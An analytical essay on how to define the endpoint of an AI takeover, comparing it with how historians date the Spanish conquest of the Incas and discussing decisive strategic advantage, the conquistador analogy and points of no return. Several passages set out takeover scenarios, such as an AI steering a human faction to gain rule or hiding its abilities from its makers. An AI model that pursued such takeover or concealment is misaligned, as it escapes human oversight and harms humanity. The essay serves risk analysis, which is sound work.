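# When an AI takeover would count as complete: endpoints in definitions of takeover and human disempowerment

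## How historians decide when a conquest is finished

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over the world and people lose it. Researchers, forecasters and governments also use terms such as "loss of control" and "human disempowerment", and some of them estimate when it might happen and how likely it is. They disagree about the endpoint, meaning the event or condition that would make the takeover complete. Some writers place the endpoint at the moment when an AI system could dominate the world if it tried. Others place it at the last moment when people could have prevented the outcome, at the permanent loss of human power, or at the loss of society's ability to correct its own course. These endpoints could be years apart.

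No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can test a proposed endpoint against a real case. Historians of conquest do have real cases, but they can still date the completion of the same conquest decades apart. EBSCO's reference article *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* dates the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire, the state that ruled much of the Andes until the 1530s, to 1532–1537. In the catalogue of the Musée du quai Branly in Paris, the subject heading for R. Alan Covey's *Inca apocalypse*, a recent history of the conquest, gives 1522–1548. Other accounts continue to 1572. These sources agree on the main events but differ on what it takes to finish a conquest.

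### Six completion criteria

Historians seldom announce the test they are using. Their choice of dates usually rests on one all the same, and it is possible to separate at least six. This sorting is a convenience for comparison and has no standing in the discipline. A completion criterion, then, is a test for deciding on what date a conquest or takeover was finished:

- Military superiority: the conqueror can defeat any force that the other side is able to raise.
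- Capture of the ruler or the capital: the conqueror holds the person or the place from which the old state gave its orders.
- Effective administration: the conqueror's officials tax, judge and appoint, and people on the whole obey them.
- The end of organised resistance: no opposing force with its own leaders and territory is still holding out.
- Acceptance by the governed: the conquered population treats the new rule as permanent, or as rightful.
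- No later reversal: nobody afterwards overturned the result.

Historians can apply the test of no later reversal only with decades of hindsight. The test of acceptance is ambiguous, because people may resign themselves to a government they expect to last and still think it has no right to rule them. A historian who relies on acceptance therefore has to say whether it means resignation or belief in the government's right to rule.

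### The Inca case, 1532 to 1572

On 16 November 1532 the Spanish conquistador Francisco Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the plaza of Cajamarca, a city in the northern highlands. According to Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, 168 Spaniards ambushed and seized Atahualpa and massacred his guards. Pizarro collected a huge ransom but had Atahualpa killed the following July, then marched south. In November 1533 his men and their Andean allies entered Cuzco, the imperial capital. Manco Inca, a young lord who opposed Atahualpa's faction, helped them occupy it.

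The Spaniards and Manco's court shared Cuzco for more than two years. In 1536 Manco turned on the Spaniards and besieged the city for ten months. When the siege failed, he withdrew into the mountains of Vilcabamba, where he and then three of his sons kept an Inca government going until 1572. *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, the opening chapter of a volume of translated documents, describes how the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, ended it by declaring a war of "fire and blood" and sending a large force into the region. The force captured the last of the sons, Tupac Amaru, and the Spaniards executed him in Cuzco.

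The six criteria give these dates for the same events:

| Criterion | Date of completion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of the ruler | November 1532 | Pizarro seizes Atahualpa at Cajamarca |
| Capture of the capital | November 1533 | Spaniards and their allies enter Cuzco |
| Military superiority | 1532 or 1537 | Cajamarca, or the failure of Manco's siege |
| Effective administration | About 1550, or the 1570s | A working colonial regime, or Toledo's reforms |
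| Acceptance by the governed | 1540s, 1566 or never | Depends on what counts as acceptance |
| End of organised resistance | 1572 | Fall of Vilcabamba, capture of Tupac Amaru |
| No later reversal | Only in hindsight | No Inca government returned |

The date when the conquest counts as finished shifts by forty years depending on the criterion. Several rows also list more than one date, because even a chosen criterion can be ambiguous.

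The capture of the ruler is the endpoint best known to general readers. Jared Diamond's bestseller *Guns, Germs, and Steel* presents Cajamarca, where the Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, as a battle of world-changing significance. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, finds that stance exaggerated and prefers the caution of the historians William Prescott and John Hemming, who treated the ambush as an important moment in a drawn-out conquest. Events in the following months support the cautious reading. Lamana (2008), in *Domination without Dominance*, reconstructed the first two decades of contact from archives in Peru, Spain and elsewhere, and Gose (2010) reviews his findings in *Exploding Official Accounts of the Spanish Conquest of Peru*. Provincial delegations kept coming to pay ritual homage to the captive Atahualpa. When the Spaniards wanted gold, he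 steered them towards his enemies' shrines, so that their looting served his purposes as well as theirs. Gose warns that Lamana trusts the chronicler Juan de Betanzos too readily, since Betanzos had married into Atahualpa's surviving family and wrote some twenty years after the events.

The evidence on military superiority is mixed. Lamana attributes the Spanish victory at Cajamarca to fear rather than to unquestionable superiority in arms. Four years later, in 1536, Manco's army overran the fortress of Sacsayhuaman above Cuzco and nearly took the city. In 1538 Manco surrounded an exhausted Spanish contingent near the town of Oncoy and won his most decisive victory of those years, and he raided the road between Cuzco and Lima so often that the Spaniards founded a new town to protect it. A defender of the early date can reply that the siege of Cuzco failed, so the Spaniards must have been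 stronger all along and the siege merely revealed it. That may be right, but it relies on knowing the outcome, and anyone in Cuzco during the siege had good reason to doubt that the Spaniards were stronger.

The Spaniards set up a formal administration almost at once. Pizarro founded a town council in Cuzco and handed out *encomiendas*, grants of native labour and tribute. Lamana argues that he did so chiefly to shut out rival Spaniards. The Spaniards left Inca politics and ritual alone, and Pizarro did not dare to read Manco the formal demand that he become a vassal of the Spanish crown, contrary to the official Spanish account. After Manco fled, his half-brother Paullu sided with the Spaniards and continued to preside over Inca state ceremonies, often with the church's complicity. Lamana places the emergence of a functioning colonial regime around 1550, and Gose adds that colonial domination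 was still a relatively open question when Paullu died in 1549. Covey places the end of the conquest later still. According to Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Covey counts Toledo's forced resettlement, labour regimes and destruction of land titles as part of the conquest, whereas earlier historians would have called them its aftermath.

The Vilcabamba years show how far acceptance and resistance can overlap. According to Lamana, Andean people realized only in the 1540s that the Spaniards might be there for good. Manco's eldest son, Sayri Tupac, left Vilcabamba in 1557, after years of negotiation, in return for a rich estate near Cuzco. His brother Titu Cusi signed the Treaty of Acobamba in August 1566, which conceded Spanish rule, admitted a Spanish overseer and promised his own conversion. On a legal view, the conquest was then complete.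 But Titu Cusi's submission was limited, because he stayed in Vilcabamba and still controlled who could enter and leave his territory. Inca soldiers forced a missionary to turn back when he tried to leave the region in 1569, and when Titu Cusi took two priests to the town of Vilcabamba in 1570, he kept them outside it.

Spanish rule in Peru ended in the 1820s, when the colony became independent. The new republic did not restore the Inca state, so it would be odd to say that the conquest of the Incas had failed after three centuries. Later reversal can be used to test whether a conquest was finished only if the test specifies what would have to be restored.

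### Restall on premature claims of completion

The historian Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the people who first recorded the Spanish conquests had a stake in the date given for their completion. One of his seven myths is the "myth of completion", the belief that the Spaniards finished their conquests quickly and thoroughly.

Restall's explanation begins with the financial arrangement between the crown and the conquistadors, which SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes. The crown sold contracts and granted titles, while the conquistadors paid for their own expeditions and could be imprisoned if they fell short of the crown's idea of success. They usually claimed their rewards through a *probanza de mérito* (proof of merit), a report sent to the king when they completed their work, asking for offices and pensions.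 Restall traces most of the mythology of the conquest, including its "rapid rush to completion", to these reports, in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Origins of the Conquistador Genre* (2012). Thousands of the reports survive. Most were archived unread, but a few, such as Hernán Cortés's letters from Mexico, sold well in at least five languages and shaped later histories.

An early end date also changed how later fighting was classified, including in law. Once a conquistador had declared a province conquered, its inhabitants were subjects, and those who kept fighting were committing treason, which carried the death penalty. Spaniards called the campaigns against them "pacification". Historians still speak of a "Great Maya Revolt" in Yucatán, although a revolt requires an existing government.

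Restall counters claims that the conquest was complete with a long record of how it remained unfinished. In the extract in Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012), he cites the Araucanians of Chile, who resisted into the nineteenth century, and the Maya of Yucatán, who in 1847 pushed the frontier back to where it had been in the sixteenth. Even inside the conquered areas, most native people lived for centuries in their own communities under their own elders. The Spaniards generally did not try to govern them directly, because they needed self-governing towns to supply labour and food. Native leaders had their own reasons to compromise, and their willingness to do so helped create the impression of a colonial peace.

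An early review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complained that Restall sometimes set up straw men and that earlier revisionists had already dissected much of what he attacked. This criticism challenges the book's novelty but does not refute its argument about incentives. Dyck, reviewing the field twenty years later, judges that the book has aged well, and two of the newer histories of Mexico he discusses continue past the fall of the Aztec capital. Restall has since admitted that he was not sceptical enough about some of his sources.

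A more serious problem is that Restall sets a very high standard for a complete conquest. He writes that, from the native point of view, the conquest could never be complete as long as the *altepetl* and the *ayllu*, the native communities of central Mexico and the Andes, still existed. Hardly any conquest would meet that standard, so the word "complete" would no longer distinguish one case from another. The wars in Chile and Yucatán are also evidence only that Spain had not conquered all of the Americas, not that the Inca state outlived 1572.

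In Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Restall rejects 13 August 1521, the day the Aztec capital surrendered, as the end of the conquest of Mexico. Spaniards had made up less than one per cent of the besieging army, about a thousand of them were left, and they were very far from controlling the country. Campaigns in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years, so he dates the conquest period from 1517 to 1547. This is consistent with his answer of "never", which depends on whether native self-government had disappeared rather than on when the invasion wars in one region stopped.

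### Four questions behind one date

Much of the confusion comes from mixing criteria for four different questions: who could win, who has won, whether the result can be undone, and who is judging.

Military superiority, meaning which side could win, may be settled before anyone knows it. During Manco's rising, Andean peoples such as the Huancas and the Chachapoyas, whom historians long counted as firm allies of Spain, were divided among themselves over whether Inca power was really finished, even though their lives depended on judging correctly.

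An observer can tell who has won at the time by checking who holds the ruler, runs the courts and faces no enemy in the field, but these signs do not show whether the result can be undone. By early 1536 the Spaniards had killed one Inca emperor, occupied his capital and set up a council there, yet within months they came close to losing the city. Whether a result is reversible depends on later events, which historians can look back on. Gose warns that people understand a rapidly changing situation differently in hindsight than they did while they were in it, and later testimony can make the outcome look more certain than it was.

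When a conquest ended can also depend on whose view a historian takes, which most accounts leave unstated. For Spaniards, Restall writes, one dramatic incident could stand for the whole conquest, while native people lived through a long process of negotiation and accommodation. He borrows the term "double mistaken identity" from the historian James Lockhart. Spaniards believed that they controlled the native population, while native people believed that they still owed allegiance to their own local rulers, and each side was partly right. The disagreement has not quite ended. Hugo Sánchez, a street vendor in Mexico City, said in 2006, "I don't think they're done conquering us yet," a remark that opens Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*.

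### The main definitions in the AI debate

Writers on AI have given the decisive moment several names, and they differ in which of the four questions they put first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, a concept similar to military superiority. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo treats the point of no return as the date that matters. This is the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Permanent disempowerment is the lasting loss of power by nearly all of humanity, with or without extinction. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the erosion of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, focus on society's ability to notice that things are going wrong, decide on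 a change and carry it out. Governments use "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside human control, and their definitions differ on whether humans must be unable to regain it.

Kokotajlo's definition is unusual in tying the endpoint to a particular group of people. It sets the endpoint at the time when that group can no longer make a difference, and another group, with other means, might reach that point earlier or later. Historians of Peru can look back to see whether the conquest lasted, but all of these definitions have to rest on a forecast, because they require permanence and nobody can wait three centuries to check.

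The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest example, but the term also covers a collapse from which civilisation could never recover, or a future in which people survive with no prospect of a better one. An existential catastrophe differs from an AI takeover because an asteroid could cause one without any AI, and one can at least imagine AI systems taking power and leaving humanity's prospects intact.

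An outcome can be unipolar, with one dominant agent, or multipolar, with many agents of comparable power. Peru after the siege of Cuzco was closer to multipolar. Pizarro's former partner Diego de Almagro was killed in 1538, Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541, and in 1546 Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo, in revolt against the king, killed the viceroy. Meanwhile, Manco's court held Vilcabamba. No single party ruled the country in those years, yet the Incas had already lost most of their empire. If a definition of takeover requires one clear winner, it gives no completion date for such a world, however little power its former rulers have left.

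## Having the power to dominate the world

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether one project to build machine intelligence might gain "technological and other advantages" large enough to let it dominate the world. This endpoint is a capacity, so its holder need not have attacked anyone or even decided to.

Bostrom distinguishes the advantage from what its holder does with it, and he is most interested in its use to create a singleton. Bostrom (2005) introduced that term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain. Bostrom counts a world democracy as a possible singleton, as well as a set of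 global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. A takeover on his account therefore has two stages, gaining the advantage and then creating the singleton, and a writer who wants to give a single date for the takeover has to choose one.

The best argument for choosing the earlier stage is that once an AI system can seize control whenever it chooses, governments, rival companies and the public can no longer change the outcome by resisting. The system might act at once or wait ten years. The delay would matter enormously to people living through those years, but they couldn't stop the takeover in either case. The last moment when anyone else could have affected the outcome may also pass unobserved. Bostrom describes a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, and writes that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is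 already lost."

The argument depends on the words "whenever it likes", and few real advantages are that strong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reassessment of his own post about decisive strategic advantage (DSA), Kokotajlo points out that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck. If failure is possible, a definition has to include the chance of success that makes an advantage decisive, and Bostrom's gives no figure.

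### How a lead becomes decisive

The advantage also depends on how strong everyone else is. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom therefore looks at the gap between a leader and its nearest rival. He lists six Cold War technology races, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently targeted warheads, and puts the gaps at roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months.

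Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. In Bostrom's example, a project takes one year to get from human-level AI to a system vastly more capable than all of humanity. Nine months in, it reaches what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. A rival following the same path six months behind reaches the crossover in month 15. From month 12 to month 15, the leader has a vastly superior system while the rival still depends mainly on human engineers. Bostrom thinks the leader could use this time to disable its competitors and make its control permanent.

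A six-month lead would matter little if the same transition took decades. The example also makes two assumptions that critics dispute: that progress accelerates sharply near the end, and that a more intelligent system can quickly turn its intelligence into power over the physical world.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own in 1949. Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or may have been in a position to achieve one. The second, weaker claim is easier to defend, because a country that still has to build the weapons it needs does not yet have the power to dominate the world. In the coercive strategy Bostrom describes, the United States would first have made an all-out effort to enlarge its arsenal, and only then threatened,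 and if necessary carried out, a first strike on the industry behind any rival nuclear programme.

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought this war, so nobody can know whether the American advantage was decisive, but there are other reasons to doubt it. The Soviet Union had lost a large part of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still won the Second World War, so losing several cities might not have defeated it. American bombers would also have had to get through its air defences. But the Soviet Union could not have retaliated in kind, and American factories could have kept producing bombs.

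The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both wanted the United States to launch or threaten a first strike against the Soviet Union. Pimpale's essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* extends the period of American nuclear advantage to the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first lacked practical means of delivering its bombs. Senior officers argued for "preventive war", but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, recoiled from the likely death toll, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

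The United States also tried a peaceful route with the Baruch plan of 1946, under which it would have given up its nuclear monopoly and placed uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote him, and he refused. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the voting balance would have secured American dominance for a generation. If so, Stalin blocked a settlement that would have given the United States much of what a decisive advantage is supposed to give, and Washington was not willing to force him to accept it.

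If the United States had a decisive nuclear advantage in 1945 and declined to use it, then a definition that dates takeover by capacity implies that it took over the world that year and lost it when the Soviet Union got the bomb. Pimpale instead says that an advantage is not decisive if its holder would never use it. He requires both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. On this test, a germ that killed 99 per cent of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

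Pimpale's amendment removes the odd result for 1945, but it makes the endpoint depend on the holder's state of mind. An election could then create or end a decisive strategic advantage without any change in the weapons. Bostrom's version avoids this problem but counts advantages that lapse. The nuclear case also weakens the argument that nobody else matters once the advantage exists. Soviet scientists mattered because they ended the monopoly, and so did the Americans who argued against a first strike. Gaining the advantage is the last moment at which others matter only if the holder can keep it and cannot be persuaded by others.

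### Why an AI might act where a state held back

Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations tend not to use such an advantage, and argues that an AI might lack all of them. One is that people value additional resources less than those they already have. A state, for example, will not usually risk losing all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI's goals could make every additional unit of resources worth as much as the last, so it might accept such a gamble.

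People also settle for what is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, rather than aim for the best expected result. They are unsure what would happen after an irreversible and unprecedented act, and they know that revolutions often disappoint their leaders. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent system might see its situation more clearly and so have less reason to hesitate.

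Conspirators must also fear one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and exclude the other forty. But thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. So each of the original hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified AI would not face the risk that its allies would exclude it.

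The remaining reason is that conquest by nuclear war would have taken an almost unthinkable toll in lives and money, even during the monopoly. A state with a much larger technological lead might be able to disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade most of their populations to disarm voluntarily. Bostrom expects such a first strike would be far more tempting.

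These arguments show that an AI need not share human restraint, but whether it would depends on its goals. The point about conspirators also assumes a single agent with one set of goals. If several AI systems with different goals had to act together, each would have to worry about what the others would do after they won.

Pimpale argues that any actor, human or machine, who wants to dominate the world and is nearly certain of success has a strong incentive to take the first workable opportunity, because competitors may catch up. If that is right, the actor would use its advantage soon after gaining it, and it would hardly matter which of the two events a definition picked. However, the United States had the same incentive in the late 1940s and did not take the opportunity.

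### Kokotajlo on short leads

Bostrom's case is strongest if AI improves suddenly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual change, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many projects advancing together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that picture for the sake of argument. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

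Kokotajlo began with war between states and borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. At those times, a thirty-year lead would therefore have given a state about a 90 per cent chance of conquering the world. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should have the same effect, and if it runs a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should. Technology companies sometimes have leads that long. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States.

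Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies, funded by investors or governments, using everyone else's published research while keeping their own discoveries secret. One objection is that other projects might form a coalition against the leader, as countries can do through trade embargoes. He replied that AI research would be harder to pool than trade because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Even a successful coalition would be another project that could gain the advantage.

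Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader is 30 ideas ahead and the rival finds 10 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 300 ideas ahead. That is very hard if it makes only a tenth of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, which helps its rivals just as much. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

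Kokotajlo kept part of his position. He still thought that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be decisive if somebody managed to keep it, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain the advantage. The dispute is therefore largely about how concentrated AI research will be when progress speeds up. By the time he wrote the review, Kokotajlo had moved his attention from decisive strategic advantage to points of no return.

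### The conquistadors as a precedent

Kokotajlo (2020) made another argument, which does not require a large technological lead, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He compared Cortés and Pizarro with Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans. All three men fought much larger powers, had a lot to learn about them, and quarrelled with their own side. Their weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly. Kokotajlo credits their success to a moderate technological lead combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience.

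He infers that an AI could take over without miraculous technology. It might advise one human faction in a war against another and end the war as the real ruler, using the people who obeyed it to put down those who did not.

The conquistadors' reliance on local allies is an obvious difficulty for the analogy. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors made the final assault on the Aztec capital. A critic commenting on his follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, argued that the Spaniards had used local allies to destroy fairly new and hugely unpopular empires, and that most of the population came under anyone's control only much later. Kokotajlo counts winning allies as part of the conquistadors' skill, and an AI might be good at it too. But resentment of Aztec rule predated the Spaniards, and a small force facing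 a more united opponent could not count on the same help.

Taking rulers hostage raises a similar problem. Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler and gave orders through him. After reading further, Kokotajlo listed the Incas' obedience to the captive Atahualpa among their serious mistakes. The method works where one person commands an empire and his subjects keep obeying him after his capture. The world now has nearly two hundred governments, and most have rules for replacing a leader who cannot act freely.

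The longest dispute was about disease. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the conquistador post, argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases were the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir around 1526, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that even if an epidemic had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 per cent, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards. Barnett rejected this arithmetic because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command and may stop functioning as a state. He also objected that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports.

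Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this after reading three long history books. Before opening one of them, a nineteenth-century narrative of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, he wrote down his predictions, which is a good safeguard against reading only for support. He concluded that without the disease Cortés would have had more than a ten per cent chance of success, and possibly more than fifty, since he had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. The critic who commented on that post warned, as Restall does, that the idea of Cortés as conqueror comes partly from the conquistadors' own propaganda. Kokotajlo said in a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

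Even if Kokotajlo is right about the causes, the conquistadors are an awkward example of decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's definition includes "other advantages" besides technology. If these include allies Pizarro had not yet won and a civil war he did not start, then he had a decisive advantage over the Incas in 1532, but no one could have identified it until he won, so it cannot be used to date a takeover in advance. If they do not, Pizarro won without a decisive advantage, and an AI might do the same.

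### Destruction without domination

The EA Forum's entry suggests that complete world domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a ruler might need to be safe from every existing and future attack. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses this difference to object to Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". An AI that could never have ruled the world, and so never had a decisive strategic advantage, might still launch an attack that destroyed both humanity and itself.

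Sotala proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose "a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. He adds that an AI that turned against its makers might only be trying to gain some autonomy and protect itself from more powerful AI systems, rather than wanting to rule.

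Sotala's threshold is more useful than Bostrom's for planning against disasters, but it is too low as an endpoint for takeover. The Second World War killed far more than ten million people, and humanity kept control of its future. Sotala's example of mutual destruction still shows that the worst outcome can happen without a takeover in Bostrom's sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different objection, that many AI systems could together leave humanity powerless even if none of them could dominate the rest.

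### Would a lead in AI be enough?

Pimpale thinks large language models have made a decisive advantage less likely than it looked in 2014. Bostrom's contemporaries often imagined a program that could rewrite itself within hours. Language models need long training, so Pimpale expects reaching strong superintelligence to take months or years at best. Several projects would probably reach it at about the same time.

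He also collects objections to the idea that intelligence converts easily into military power. A new weapon needs a good design, but also energy, materials and physical experiments. Armed forces have to integrate it with what they already have, it may fail in the field, and secrets can leak. Above all, the victim may be able to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence rests on the expectation that a country will survive a first strike and hit back hard enough to make the attack pointless. To have a decisive advantage, an attacker would have to overcome this deterrent. It might destroy every missile and submarine, kill the leaders who would order the reply, shelter its own population, or not care about its losses.

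The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the possibility of dominance seriously. In his commentary *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the military danger as "superweapons", including advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyber weapons. According to Pimpale, *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rival states to foresee the advantage and attack the leading project before it gains it, by hacking or with missiles. Frontier AI development is vulnerable to both.

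If rivals can and will do this, a decisive advantage may never arise. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, and Bostrom gives reasons they might not. Intelligence agencies might misread a software project that needs no unusual equipment, and political leaders might ignore a correct warning. The sabotage argument also concerns states that threaten one another, so it applies less well to an AI that hides its abilities from the company that built it.

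### The likeness to a decisive battle

Bostrom's endpoint resembles military superiority in a conquest, or the battle that reveals it. Historians who study what came after such battles usually treat them as a beginning, much as Prescott and Hemming treated Cajamarca. Similarly, an AI that could defeat any opponent would still have to do so and then govern or replace what it had defeated, and a definition that requires only the capacity to win omits these steps.

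The comparison fails in some important respects. The Spaniards needed native labour and food, which gave native leaders bargaining power for generations after the fighting. An AI system that could run mines, factories and power stations with machines would not need human cooperation, so the long negotiation seen in colonial Peru might never take place. If the system depended on human workers for years, they would keep some bargaining power, and Bostrom's endpoint would count the takeover as complete too early.

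The Aztecs also had time to learn, and Kokotajlo found that they adapted to Spanish tactics fairly quickly, though they lost battles in the process. But in Bostrom's example the gap widens after the crossover, so the weaker side would fall further behind each month even as it gained experience.

A battle also has a date, and everyone in the plaza at Cajamarca knew that something had happened, even if they later disagreed about what it meant. An AI system, however, could gain the power to dominate the world during an ordinary week of training or testing, with no event for anyone to record.

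## The moment when it becomes too late to act

People who hope to prevent an AI takeover cannot wait to act until an AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, because that could happen without anyone noticing. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo proposed that they plan around an earlier date, the point of no return. "AI takeover" usually suggests AI systems in firm political control, giving people orders and monopolising violence. Kokotajlo argues that people working on AI risk may lose their chance to prevent this outcome years before it happens, and perhaps before anyone has deployed a superhuman system.

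The idea came out of conversations about careers. Suppose someone expects AI systems to take political control in 2040 and begins a long training program that will finish in 2036. If the point of no return falls in 2033, the training will finish three years too late, even though it ends four years before the takeover. Kokotajlo later added that a decision about graduate school should also allow for points of no return unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

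Kokotajlo credits Ord with the same idea about existential risk in general. Ord's example was climate change, where the effects arrive so late that people could pass a point of no return long before the damage appears. Kokotajlo quotes Ord's recommendation to focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time when the event happens.

This is hard to fault as planning advice. But it doesn't justify dating the takeover to the point of no return, because AI systems might not hold any power yet at that point.

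### Kokotajlo's three examples

In the first example, a developer has built a superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, and still keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other developers will soon finish their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unaligned AGI, which only another unaligned AGI could oppose. Kokotajlo considers it too late to act at that stage, even if the AI then takes years to conquer the world.

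The example is convincing for researchers whose main tool is persuasion. But the same day might not be too late for a government that could shut down the rivals' data centres.

The second example does not require a superhuman system. Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the techniques for making them safe. The AIs earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or keep them out of positions of power. The researchers wish they had done more safety work earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

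*AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, a later essay, describes a similar threshold, at which people could still switch the systems off in theory, but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so." A commenter on the essay objected that political will comes and goes, and asked how it could then have a point of no return. The objection succeeds unless something prevents the will from coming back. A government that merely finds AI profitable might change its mind after a serious accident, but that would be much harder for one that could no longer collect taxes or supply its army without AI systems.

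In the third example, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion. Persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that nobody can get AI projects or governments to take the risk seriously, because factions with more money and data dominate their attention. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the people working on AI risk have also become worse at finding the truth, so they would have trouble noticing that they had passed their point of no return.

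Humans could lose the chance to prevent a takeover long before they lose power. *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's nonprofit forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours. On that timeline, the last good chance to prevent the takeover could come during those three years or before them.

### The ball and the net

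The main criticism came in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover*. The critic agreed that people have to intervene before an outcome to prevent it, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. The critic argued that the point exists only relative to a particular set of interventions, which makes it part of someone's planning.

The critic gives the example of a 1 kg ball falling with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose someone drops it from 200 metres. Ignoring air resistance, it lands after about 6.4 seconds. Its momentum, which is its mass times its speed, grows by 9.8 kg·m/s every second. A net that can hold 19.6 kg·m/s will catch the ball only during the first 2 seconds, and one that can hold 49 kg·m/s only during the first 5.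 A net that can hold 98 kg·m/s will catch it at any moment, because its momentum is only about 63 kg·m/s when it lands, so with that net there is no point of no return before the impact.

In general, a net that can hold a momentum of X gives a point of no return at X/9.8 seconds. The critic complained that people may reason in the wrong order, using the ball's point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy when that point depends on the net. Similarly, someone who asks how long humanity has to prevent an AI takeover must first say what humanity might do about it.

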